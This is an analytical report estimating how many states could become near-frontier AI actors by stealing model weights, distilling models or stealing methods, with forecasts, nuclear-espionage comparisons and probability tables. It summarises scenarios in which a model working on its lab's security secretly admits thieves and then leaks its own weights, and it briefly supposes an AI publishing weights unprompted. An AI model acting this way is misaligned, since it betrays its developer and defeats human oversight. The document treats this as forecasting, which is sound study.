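Open-weight models keep improving and eventually catch up with a stolen one. Write *g* for the number of months by which open-weight models trail, and *d*, as before, for the months from a model's release until the thief gets it working. The theft gives the state something it couldn't have downloaded for about

$$g - d$$

months.

| Age of the stolen model when it starts work | Advantage if open models trail by 4 months | Advantage if they trail by 7 months |
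|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| 4 months | none | 3 months |
| 6 months | none | 1 month |

Copying that takes 60 days uses up two months of this seven-month advantage before the thief's engineers start work. If checks on the laboratory's answers stretched the copying to 200 days, the thief would finish about when an equally good open-weight model appeared.

The lag also affects whether a theft changes a state's status. Open-weight models now meet a nine-month standard for capable actors on all of these measurements, so any state with enough chips already qualifies without theft. Open-weight models usually miss a three-month standard, so a theft could add a state if its service got the stolen model working within three months of release. A theft adds a state with chips only when the standard falls between *d* and *g*, which is a narrow range when *g* is seven months or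 less.

To stay continuously ahead of open-weight models, a service must steal a new model every *g − d* months, or every four months if *g* is seven and *d* is three. Breaking in from scratch three times a year would be very hard, and each attempt might expose the others. An intruder who stayed hidden inside a laboratory could copy each new model as it appeared, which favours patient services such as China's.

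The gain could also outlast the stolen model if the thief used the model to speed up its own AI research. Dean argues that a lead in AI systems that accelerate research can compound, because each improvement helps to produce the next. In his scenario, China is about six months behind when it steals the best American model in early 2027. A thief with a strong laboratory could also study the weights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say reveal some of the methods used to produce them. It could use the stolen model to train its own models, and the developer could not stop this by closing an account. Only a state that already trains good models could do much of this.

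### Unreleased and restricted models

Epoch AI and AISI measure the lag of open-weight models, *g*, from release dates, but laboratories often use a model internally before releasing it. If a company does so for *h* months, and the thief gets the model working *d* months after the company finishes it, the thief's advantage over open-weight models is *h + g − d* months. With three months of internal use, a seven-month lag and three months for the thief to get the model working, the advantage would be seven months, compared with four if the company had released the model immediately.

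Some models are never released to the general public. Anthropic has restricted Mythos, its strongest model for cyber security, to participants in the Project Glasswing programme, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Developers elsewhere can't query such a model and learn from its answers, so they may take longer to match it.

The measured lag may therefore be a poor guide for the most sensitive models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen, and open-weight models may take longer than usual to match them. Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, was more worried, because he thought open models might be only five to seven months behind and could soon have similar cyber skills (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier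 models*).

Models a few months apart can also differ greatly in ability, as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did on AISI's Zero Energy test. An intelligence service that stole a model like Astra could do things that no open-weight model would allow, even if only for half a year.

### The distillation campaigns

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of copying abilities from American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The White House made a similar accusation in April in a memo to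 federal agencies, described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

A developer distils a model by sending it many questions and training another model to give similar answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The American companies object because their terms of use forbid customers to build competing models this way, and because they don't offer their services in China.

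The agencies describe how the Chinese companies got around those restrictions. They bought access through "transfer stations", grey-market intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. Some checked whether the American company was deliberately giving them worse answers. MiniMax wrote prompts meant to make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, behave as a MiniMax product.

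In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts (Shepard 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). It attributes 151 million exchanges with Claude to the company. If an average exchange contained about 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be about 150 billion tokens, or some 600 gigabytes of text. DeepSeek's servers once produced more than that in a day. Limits on outgoing data that stop a thief from copying weights would do little against distillation, because it copies the answers that the developer sells.

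Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek copied from American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, and DeepSeek released R1 before any of the listed Claude models existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had already published. These problems cast more doubt on the details than on the main accusation, which OpenAI and Anthropic had also made, though both have a commercial interest in it.

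None of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Shepard. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to its own scientific work (Rozen and Vicens (2026), in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology*). The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry's claim about American companies has some support, since Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget.

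The agencies infer that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is weak evidence, since a company can copy a great deal and still depend mostly on its own research. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that Anthropic's figures, which cover seven Chinese laboratories, don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

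### What distillation can and cannot copy

Distillation works best for skills that show up clearly in answers. The agencies list software engineering, mathematics, legal work, writing and carrying out tasks with tools. They also say that Chinese companies extracted chains of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers. These are especially useful for training because they show how to reach an answer. By mid-2026 Z.AI had used billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for this purpose, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

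Distilling a model doesn't provide its weights. The copy learns only from answers to the questions its developer asked, and a smaller model may not be able to absorb everything in them. If safeguards block requests for help with an attack, the copy can't learn from those answers, although any programming skills it gains could still help hackers. The American agencies claim that distillation strengthens China's military and cyber capabilities. Rozen and Vicens note an earlier Reuters report that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on the output of American models.

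Developers can also secretly degrade a distilled copy. The agencies suggest giving suspected distillers answers with shallower reasoning or inconsistent styles, or quietly routing them to weaker models. These measures don't affect a thief who has the weights.

A company that relied on distillation alone would usually trail the developers of the models it copied, since it can't start copying a model until it has access to it. But a company can also learn from several American models at once, then improve the result with its own training and research. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us" is therefore too strong (National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*).

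Distillation also requires a laboratory that already has a capable model to train and enough chips to train it. Few governments can call on a company like DeepSeek, whose total spending on hardware analysts put at well over $500 million, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of V3, a figure that the agencies call misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had itself said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

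Other states can still benefit from distillation when Chinese companies publish the resulting models. Anthropic made its Fable models to offer the public some of what Mythos can do. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights. Any government that could run K3 would then gain some of the abilities of Anthropic's models. If American companies stop distillation, open-weight models may fall further behind, and stolen weights would be more useful to everyone else.

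### Stealing methods instead of weights

A spy can also take algorithmic insights, which are much easier to carry than weights. Dean compares two terabytes of weights a month with one kilobyte of secrets, about 170 words of plain text. He says the secrets need roughly a million times less bandwidth, but his figures work out to a factor of two billion. He also estimates that about 1,000 employees of a leading company could reproduce important secrets from memory. In 2025 he thought that even a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get some of these secrets.

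For RAND's July 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways to steal insights, from breaking into computers to overhearing a phone call. The experts rated human sources and careless staff as highly feasible routes even for amateurs. An employee can accidentally give away an important idea at a conference or a party.

The study sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to RAND's five grades of attacker. ISL1 and ISL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, and ISL3 adds formal classification of secrets and a programme against insider threats. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. The main principle is to divide knowledge so that few people hold all of it. Dividing knowledge slows research more than locking up a file would, because researchers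 make progress partly by talking to one another.

Almost any intelligence service could therefore steal some insights, but far fewer states could use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. They estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory whose methods are a year out of date could save almost two-thirds of its computing by catching up.

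For China, which is short of chips, that would be like nearly tripling the number it has for training. Russia would gain much less, because good methods multiply a state's computing power and Russia has hardly any. Its Chervonenkis supercomputer, which has 1,592 chips, would become as useful as one with about 4,800, still far too few to train a frontier model.

An important exception is methods that improve a finished model, such as further training or better software for planning and using tools. RAND warns that these are often cheap enough for small teams to apply to models they have downloaded. A state that can't train a frontier model could therefore use stolen insights to improve an open-weight one, though this would probably not close the whole gap. It could also sell a recipe it can't use itself to a state with the means to use it.

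Stolen insights stay useful longer than stolen weights for a state that can apply them. One method may give the state an advantage over several generations of models, until other researchers discover it or find something better. If a rival had stolen the method of training models on human feedback before its inventors published it, the rival could have used it to improve the language models it trained afterwards.

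### Which states gain most from the weights

The four ways of getting a strong model differ mainly in what they demand from the state.

| Route | What the state gets | What it needs | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading an open-weight model | a complete model, about four to seven months behind | chips to run it | until a better one appears |
| Distillation | some abilities of a model it can query | a good laboratory, training chips and working accounts | until the copied model is out of date |
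| Stealing insights | methods for making models | a good laboratory and training chips | months to years, over several models |
| Stealing weights | a complete model, possibly unreleased | a successful theft and chips to run it | about as long as the open-weight lag, less the time the theft takes |

China has the most alternatives to stealing weights. Its companies train strong models, distil American ones and could use stolen insights. The weights of a model the public can already use would give China a few months' advantage at most, unless it used them to speed up its research. Unreleased models are a better target because Chinese companies can't query them, and so can't distil them.

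Stolen weights are most useful to a state with plenty of chips and competent engineers but no frontier laboratory or legal access to American models. Russia comes closest, though it is short of chips. It can download Chinese models, but depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish them. Alibaba already offers some strong models, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through its own service. If Beijing told the others to do the same, Russia would have a much stronger reason to steal.

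Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, like Britain and France, can buy access to frontier models, so they would gain most from stealing a model that its developer or the US government refused to let them use.

Iran and North Korea would gain less from theft than their isolation suggests. They could run only a few copies of a large stolen model, and open-weight models may let them do more with the same chips. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices reflect profit margins as well as computing costs, and the cheapest model performed the worst. Still, either country might prefer many copies of a weaker model for routine hacking, and would need the stolen one only for targets the weaker model couldn't break into.

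## How many states theft could add, and how soon

Published forecasts cover whether a state, usually China, will steal a frontier model. None includes an estimate of how many states would become capable actors as a result, so that number has to be estimated step by step.

### What forecasters have said

The most detailed forecast is *AI 2027* (2025), a story about the next few years of AI by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors. In the story, China's intelligence services plan in mid-2026 to steal the weights of the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain. They think they may get only one chance, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They could steal the current model or wait for a better one and risk meeting stronger defences. Waiting is better only if the model's value rises by a larger factor than the chance of success falls. If that chance drops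 from 60 to 30 per cent, the later model has to be worth more than twice as much.

In the story, China waits until February 2027 and steals Agent-2, an unreleased model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's research into better methods. The thieves use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers, and a hardware flaw to extract the keys that confidential computing should protect. Each server sends out about 100 gigabytes of a three-terabyte file, and the whole theft takes less than two hours. The average rate is about 0.4 gigabytes a second, while the data centre can send roughly 100. The theft works only because OpenBrain has no firm upload limit. RAND gives, as an example for SL4, a yearly upload cap of 5 per cent of the file, which the second server would have reached.

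In the AI 2027 scenario, probably the best-known account of weight theft, Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails because it started too late and had not infiltrated the right places. Theft therefore adds at most one capable state, China. It adds none if a model nine months behind counts as near the frontier, because China's leading company trails OpenBrain by about six months before the theft.

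*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up from AI Futures Project, the group behind the original scenario, ends very differently. China steals model weights twice in 2027. Nobody notices the second theft, because the model being stolen works on OpenBrain's security and deliberately lets the thieves in. A month later the model leaks its own weights to public websites, so any government with enough computing power can run it without having to steal it.

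A story this specific is unlikely to come true in every detail. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the authors wanted the most plausible story they could write at that level of detail, and that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. They had called 2027 the single most likely year for AI that outperforms the best human programmers, with medians somewhat later, and in July 2025 they moved the median back by a year and a half. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, shows the authors' estimates moving later during 2025, before Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in early 2026. These revisions concern the speed of AI progress. The scenario also assumed that the leading company would reach SL3 during 2026, which is close to the ratings reported that December.

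The supplement by Dean includes a poll from an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024. Of 27 respondents, 21 agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed. The 78 per cent who agreed is not an estimate of the probability of theft, because someone who put the chance at 55 per cent and someone who put it at 95 per cent would both have agreed. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than other experts do.

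In a second poll, in January 2025, ten participants estimated a 47 per cent chance that the US government would learn of a 2027 theft within a month. By their estimate, a thief would more likely than not have at least a month before the government knew.

Prediction sites offer little evidence. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* stood at 50 per cent for a date before 2030, but hardly anyone had bet on it, and new questions on the site start at 50 per cent by default. In Metaculus' *Will the Hugging Face incident swarm be confirmed* (2026), 14 forecasters gave a 7 per cent chance that the AI agents which broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would be confirmed before 2027 to have taken OpenAI weights. No state was behind that intrusion. Both questions depend on public confirmation, so neither would count a theft that an intelligence service kept secret.

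### What stolen secrets did for nuclear programmes

Nuclear espionage is the closest precedent, because spies gave information that was expensive to produce to states that wanted the same weapon. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. Historians have long linked that speed to the spies inside the Manhattan Project (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019).

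Estimates differ on how much time espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb programme. David Holloway, a historian of the programme, believes it saved months or even years, according to Carnegie Corporation (1995). Some estimates put it at about two years (Federation of American Scientists). Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, wrote that espionage had given his researchers very important guidelines.

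American scientists had expected the Soviet Union to take longer. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that the physicist Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that it might need six years. In 1946 Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz weighed the incentives, scientific talent, technology, starting point and uranium access of Russia, France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland, and concluded that a bomb would take five years, which meant about 1951. The Soviet test came in 1949, two years earlier. If spying did save two years, Bethe and Seitz were about right on Soviet science and missed only the theft, though the match could be a coincidence.

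The article was much less accurate about the other countries, if it is read as a prediction. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland never built one. Usually far more states can do something than do it, which is a good reason to give most capable states a low probability of trying to steal a model.

The Soviet Union needed materials as well as information to build a bomb. Kurchatov had detailed reports from Klaus Fuchs and decided to follow the American route, but he still needed uranium. It came first from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and later from deposits that prisoners mined in Central Asia, according to a review of Holloway's history in The New York Review of Books. Ord (2022), a study of the bomb's lessons for other technologies, describes scientific, engineering and political prerequisites for building a bomb and gives many examples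 of countries that failed to meet them.

The designs that A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands show how differently states can use the same stolen information.

| State | When it got the designs | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1975 | probably able to build a bomb by the mid-1980s; tested in 1998 |
| Iran | from 1987, through Khan's network | first enriched uranium in 2006; no known weapon |
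| Libya | from 1997 | never had a working plant; gave up the programme in 2003 |
| North Korea | around the late 1990s | made its first bombs from plutonium; revealed an enrichment plant in 2010 |

Only Pakistan owed its first bomb to the designs. North Korea started with plutonium from its own reactor, and the designs gave it another source of bomb material. Libya had money and bought much of the equipment ready-made, but lacked the engineers to make it work. Pakistan needed about ten years, even with Khan in charge of enrichment.

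Stolen weights should work much faster than a stolen bomb blueprint, because they are a finished product that the thief doesn't have to rebuild. The thief still needs accelerator chips, just as a state with a bomb blueprint still needs fissile material. But chips are an ordinary commercial product, a state can use the same ones for any model, and many governments already control some. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were his company's problem and that money never had been (Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*). However, DeepSeek trains its own models, which takes far more chips than running a stolen one.

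Soviet atomic espionage was more like stealing a laboratory's methods than stealing its model weights. It gave Kurchatov guidance, but his programme was already strong and still had to do the work itself, as a Chinese laboratory would with a stolen American training recipe.

A successful theft of model weights is less likely than a successful theft of nuclear designs to move a state permanently into a new class, for two reasons. A stolen model falls behind within months, whereas a bomb built to Pakistan's first design would still destroy a city today. And a state that fails to steal weights can download a slightly older model for free, while nuclear weapons have no such substitute.

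Weight theft would also be harder to detect than a nuclear test. After the Soviet Union's 1949 test, weather aircraft with filters collected radioactive samples, and the United States knew within weeks that the Soviets had the bomb. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that a rival's progress in AI is much harder to judge. If a state began running a stolen model, other governments might learn of it years later or never.

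### The assumptions

The estimate uses the chain of steps from intention to capability, with the break-in and the copying combined into one step. For each group of states *g*, containing *n* states:

$$E = \sum_g n_g \times p_g(\text{tries}) \times p_g(\text{succeeds}) \times p_g(\text{runs it}) \times p_g(\text{lacks an equal})$$

"Near the frontier" here means within six months of the best model that any laboratory has finished. Open-weight models trail by four to seven months, so theft can make a difference under this standard, but not under a nine-month one, which open-weight models already meet. "Succeeds" means the service copies the weights out and gets the model working before it is six months old.

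The probabilities in the tables below are assumptions made for this estimate, not taken from any source. A reader who disagrees with one can change it and redo the multiplication.

| Group | Number of states | Tries within 1 year | Tries within 3 years | Can run it at scale | Lacks an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Russia | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| North Korea and Iran | 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
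| Other able states, mostly American allies | 9 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The nine other states are Britain, Israel, France, Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea, India and Vietnam. Together with the United States and the four hostile states, they make up the upper estimate of 14 states that can mount an OC4 operation.

**Whether a state tries.** China has the clearest motive, and it gained another in December 2026, when US officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break some encryption standards that protect financial systems and national security information (Gupta). The NSA warned that rivals who obtained the discoveries, by theft or through their own research, could in theory decrypt a great deal of sensitive Western data (聯合新聞網). The officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread (Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models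 vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Russia would want the same software. The value for China is below 1 because an intelligence service that expects only one chance might wait, as it does in *AI 2027*.

North Korea's hackers mostly seek money, and Iran's have done best against weak targets, so both countries get lower values. The allies get 3 per cent a year each because they can buy access to American models and would lose a great deal if Washington caught them. That figure is based on the general history of spying between allies and is little better than a guess.

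The values for whether a state can run the stolen model follow from its stock of chips. China has ample chips, Russia has a limited number, and North Korea and Iran probably have enough to run only a few copies.

**Whether it lacks an equal.** For states that depend on open-weight models, the estimate is an even chance, because measurements of how far those models trail the frontier fall on both sides of six months. China is harder to judge. Its companies trail by about seven months, just outside the six-month standard, but its government could use their models before release. Sentinel, a team of forecasters, gave a 73 per cent chance that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Fable, a model of mid-2026, by March 2027. In June 2026 Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted that a Chinese model would match Mythos before the end of the year (ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*). He was promoting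 his own industry, but both predictions suggest that China could reach a given level within about nine months without theft. Anthropic has published a scenario for 2028 in which Chinese companies catch up because Washington leaves loopholes in its chip controls. The estimate for China is 0.4, which leaves a fair chance that theft would still bring it up to the standard.

**Whether the theft succeeds.** This is the only factor that changes with the laboratories' security.

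| Group | SL3, 1 year | SL3, 3 years | SL4, 1 year | SL4, 3 years | SL5, 1 year | SL5, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Russia | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| North Korea and Iran | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Other able states | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

By RAND's definition, a company at SL3 isn't expected to withstand a state, which suggests a high chance of theft, but the absence of any known theft suggests a lower one. Multiplying China's chance of trying by its chance of success gives about 32 per cent a year. At that rate from 2024 to 2026, there would be about a one-in-three chance that China had stolen nothing so far. At 70 per cent a year, that chance would be under 3 per cent, and it would be strange that Chinese companies still work so hard to distil American models.

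SL4 should stop most OC4 operations, so the values for the weaker services fall by a factor of about five. They fall less for China and Russia, which can mount OC5 operations, though hard upload limits would also make it difficult for them to copy the file in time. The 5 per cent for China at SL5 assumes one serious attempt a year and uses Dean's definition, under which a laboratory repels 95 per cent of attempts at the matching grade. Some of RAND's experts thought that nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, and they would put the figure far higher.

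### The results

For Russia at SL3 over three years, for example, the calculation is 0.85 × 0.45 × 0.4 × 0.5, or about 0.08. This table gives the expected number of added states for every group, with totals calculated before rounding.

| Group | SL3, 1 year | SL3, 3 years | SL4, 1 year | SL4, 3 years | SL5, 1 year | SL5, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
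| Russia | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.03 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| North Korea and Iran | below 0.01 | 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Other able states | 0.01 | 0.09 | below 0.01 | 0.02 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| **All** | **0.17** | **0.42** | **0.07** | **0.19** | **0.02** | **0.06** |

On these assumptions, theft is likely but adds few capable states. If the laboratories stay at SL3 for three years, an average of about 1.5 states steal a frontier model in time to use it, and the chance that at least one does is about 86 per cent if the states' results are independent. Theft adds only about 0.4 capable states on average, because the state most likely to steal a model may already have one as good, and most of the others lack chips, a motive or both. The chance that theft adds at least one capable state is about 37 per cent.

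China accounts for more than half of the total. For anyone who already counts China as a capable actor, the figure for three years at SL3 is about 0.18.

Three years at SL3 is a pessimistic assumption. If the laboratories reached SL4 after one year and stayed there, the total for three years would be about 0.3. Reaching SL4 sooner would help more than reaching SL5 later, since most of the expected loss at SL3 comes from operations that SL4 would stop. The estimates in the table also depend on all the laboratories having the same security. A service needs to steal from only one, so if a company with a frontier model stayed at SL3 while the others improved their security, the risk would remain close to that in the SL3 columns.

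### Many attempts, and states that succeed together

A laboratory that stops nine attacks out of ten would probably lose its weights to a service that attacked ten times. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 65 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, so the table puts China's chance at SL3 at 0.35 over one year and 0.65 over three, below the 0.73 that three independent years would give.

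The states' results may also depend on each other. If five states each have a 30 per cent chance of stealing a model, 1.5 of them would succeed on average, which is the number of thieves in the estimate. A connection between the thefts would not change that average, but it would make the likely outcomes very different.

| | Independent | All succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that succeed | 1.5 | 1.5 |
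| None succeeds | 17% | 70% |
| All five succeed | 0.2% | 30% |

A weakness that several services exploit, such as a flaw in a cloud provider's software, would move the outcome towards the right-hand column. Discovery of a theft would move it the other way, because the victim tightens its security and other services lose their chance. In *AI 2027*, the White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team after China's theft, which would have made a later attempt by Russia much harder.

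Several years without a theft are weaker evidence of low risk than a government might think. When the risks of theft are correlated, seven periods in ten pass without one, even though the average number of thefts is high.

### From decision to use

A government could first use a stolen model from about a month to three years after deciding to steal one. The ranges below are also judgements, but some stages have better evidence than others.

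| Stage | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access to the weights | none needed; already inside | 9 months | 2 years |
| Copying them out | a few days | 2 months | 7 months |
| Getting the model working | 3 weeks | 2 months | 6 months |
| **Total from decision to use** | **about 1 month** | **about 13 months** | **about 3 years** |
| Age of the model at first use | about 1 month | 4 months | 13 months |

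The time needed to gain access varies most. RAND allows a year for an OC4 operation and longer for OC5, and the SolarWinds hackers were inside the company for at least six months before they sent out their hidden code. An intelligence service that already has an intruder in place, as *AI 2027* assumes China does, can skip this stage. Most of the evidence on how long copying the weights takes comes from calculations, with estimates ranging from hours for a careless laboratory to about 200 days for one that checks its model's answers.

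Nobody outside an intelligence service knows how long it takes to get a stolen model running. Companies often serve a new open-weight model within days of its release, but they have its documentation and the developer's help. A thief that also took the serving code would need a few weeks, while one that had to reconstruct an unusual architecture could need half a year.

Time spent getting access doesn't age the stolen model, because the service takes whichever model is newest when it gets in, but time spent on the other two stages does. On the middle path, the model is four months old when it comes into use, so it meets the six-month standard for two more months. On the slow path, the theft succeeds but adds no states, because the model is too old to meet the standard by the time it comes into use.

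This makes the number of added states at any one time much smaller than the number over the whole period. If each successful state stole once and stayed above the line for two of the 36 months, a total of 0.42 added states would mean an average of about 0.02 at any one time. If each kept its access and stole every new model, the number could approach 0.42 late in the third year.

### Which assumption matters most

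The next table starts from the total of 0.42 for three years at SL3 and changes one assumption at a time, keeping the others fixed.

| Change | Expected number of added states |
|---|---|
| Every state already has an equal, as under a nine-month standard | 0 |
| No state has an equal | 0.97 |
| Chinese companies stop publishing weights, so no state except China has an equal | 0.60 |
| The laboratories are at SL5 | 0.06 |
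| Every attempt succeeds | 0.85 |
| None of the nine other able states tries | 0.34 |
| Each of the nine has a 50 per cent chance of trying | 0.89 |
| Every state has enough chips | 0.69 |
| Only China has enough chips | 0.25 |

The estimate depends most on whether a state already has a model as capable as the one it would steal, which moves the number of states added from zero to almost one. This is partly a matter of definition, because under a stricter definition of "near the frontier", the alternatives to theft no longer qualify. But a definition that is too strict would exclude stolen models as well. Under a three-month limit, a stolen model that is four months old at first use would be too old, and only the fast path would add any states.

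The rest depends on how far open-weight models trail. The result would move towards 0.97 if a state stole a model that its laboratory still kept for internal use, or if the Chinese government decided to keep Chinese models closed.

Security comes next, and it is the factor laboratories control. Moving from SL3 to SL5 would cut the total from 0.42 to 0.06. The range is also wide because experts disagree about what SL5 would achieve. If China's chance of success were the same at SL5 as at SL4, the total at SL5 would be about 0.14, and most of the benefit of going beyond SL4 would disappear.

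The allies' behaviour matters more than their small share of the base estimate suggests. All nine have good intelligence services, engineers and chips, so if each had an even chance of attempting theft, together they would add more than half a state to the expected total. Washington could therefore increase the number of states trying to steal the strongest models if it cut off the allies' legal access to protect those models.

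The estimate leaves out publication of the weights, which could matter more than everything else. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance over three years that a thief, an insider or an AI system acting on its own puts a near-frontier model on the internet. Suppose also that 20 governments have the chips and engineers to run it, and that half of them do not already have an equally capable model. These figures are also assumptions. Publication would then add 0.3 states on average, three-quarters of the total expected from direct theft. That average combines a 97 per cent chance of adding no states with a 3 per cent chance of adding about ten at once.
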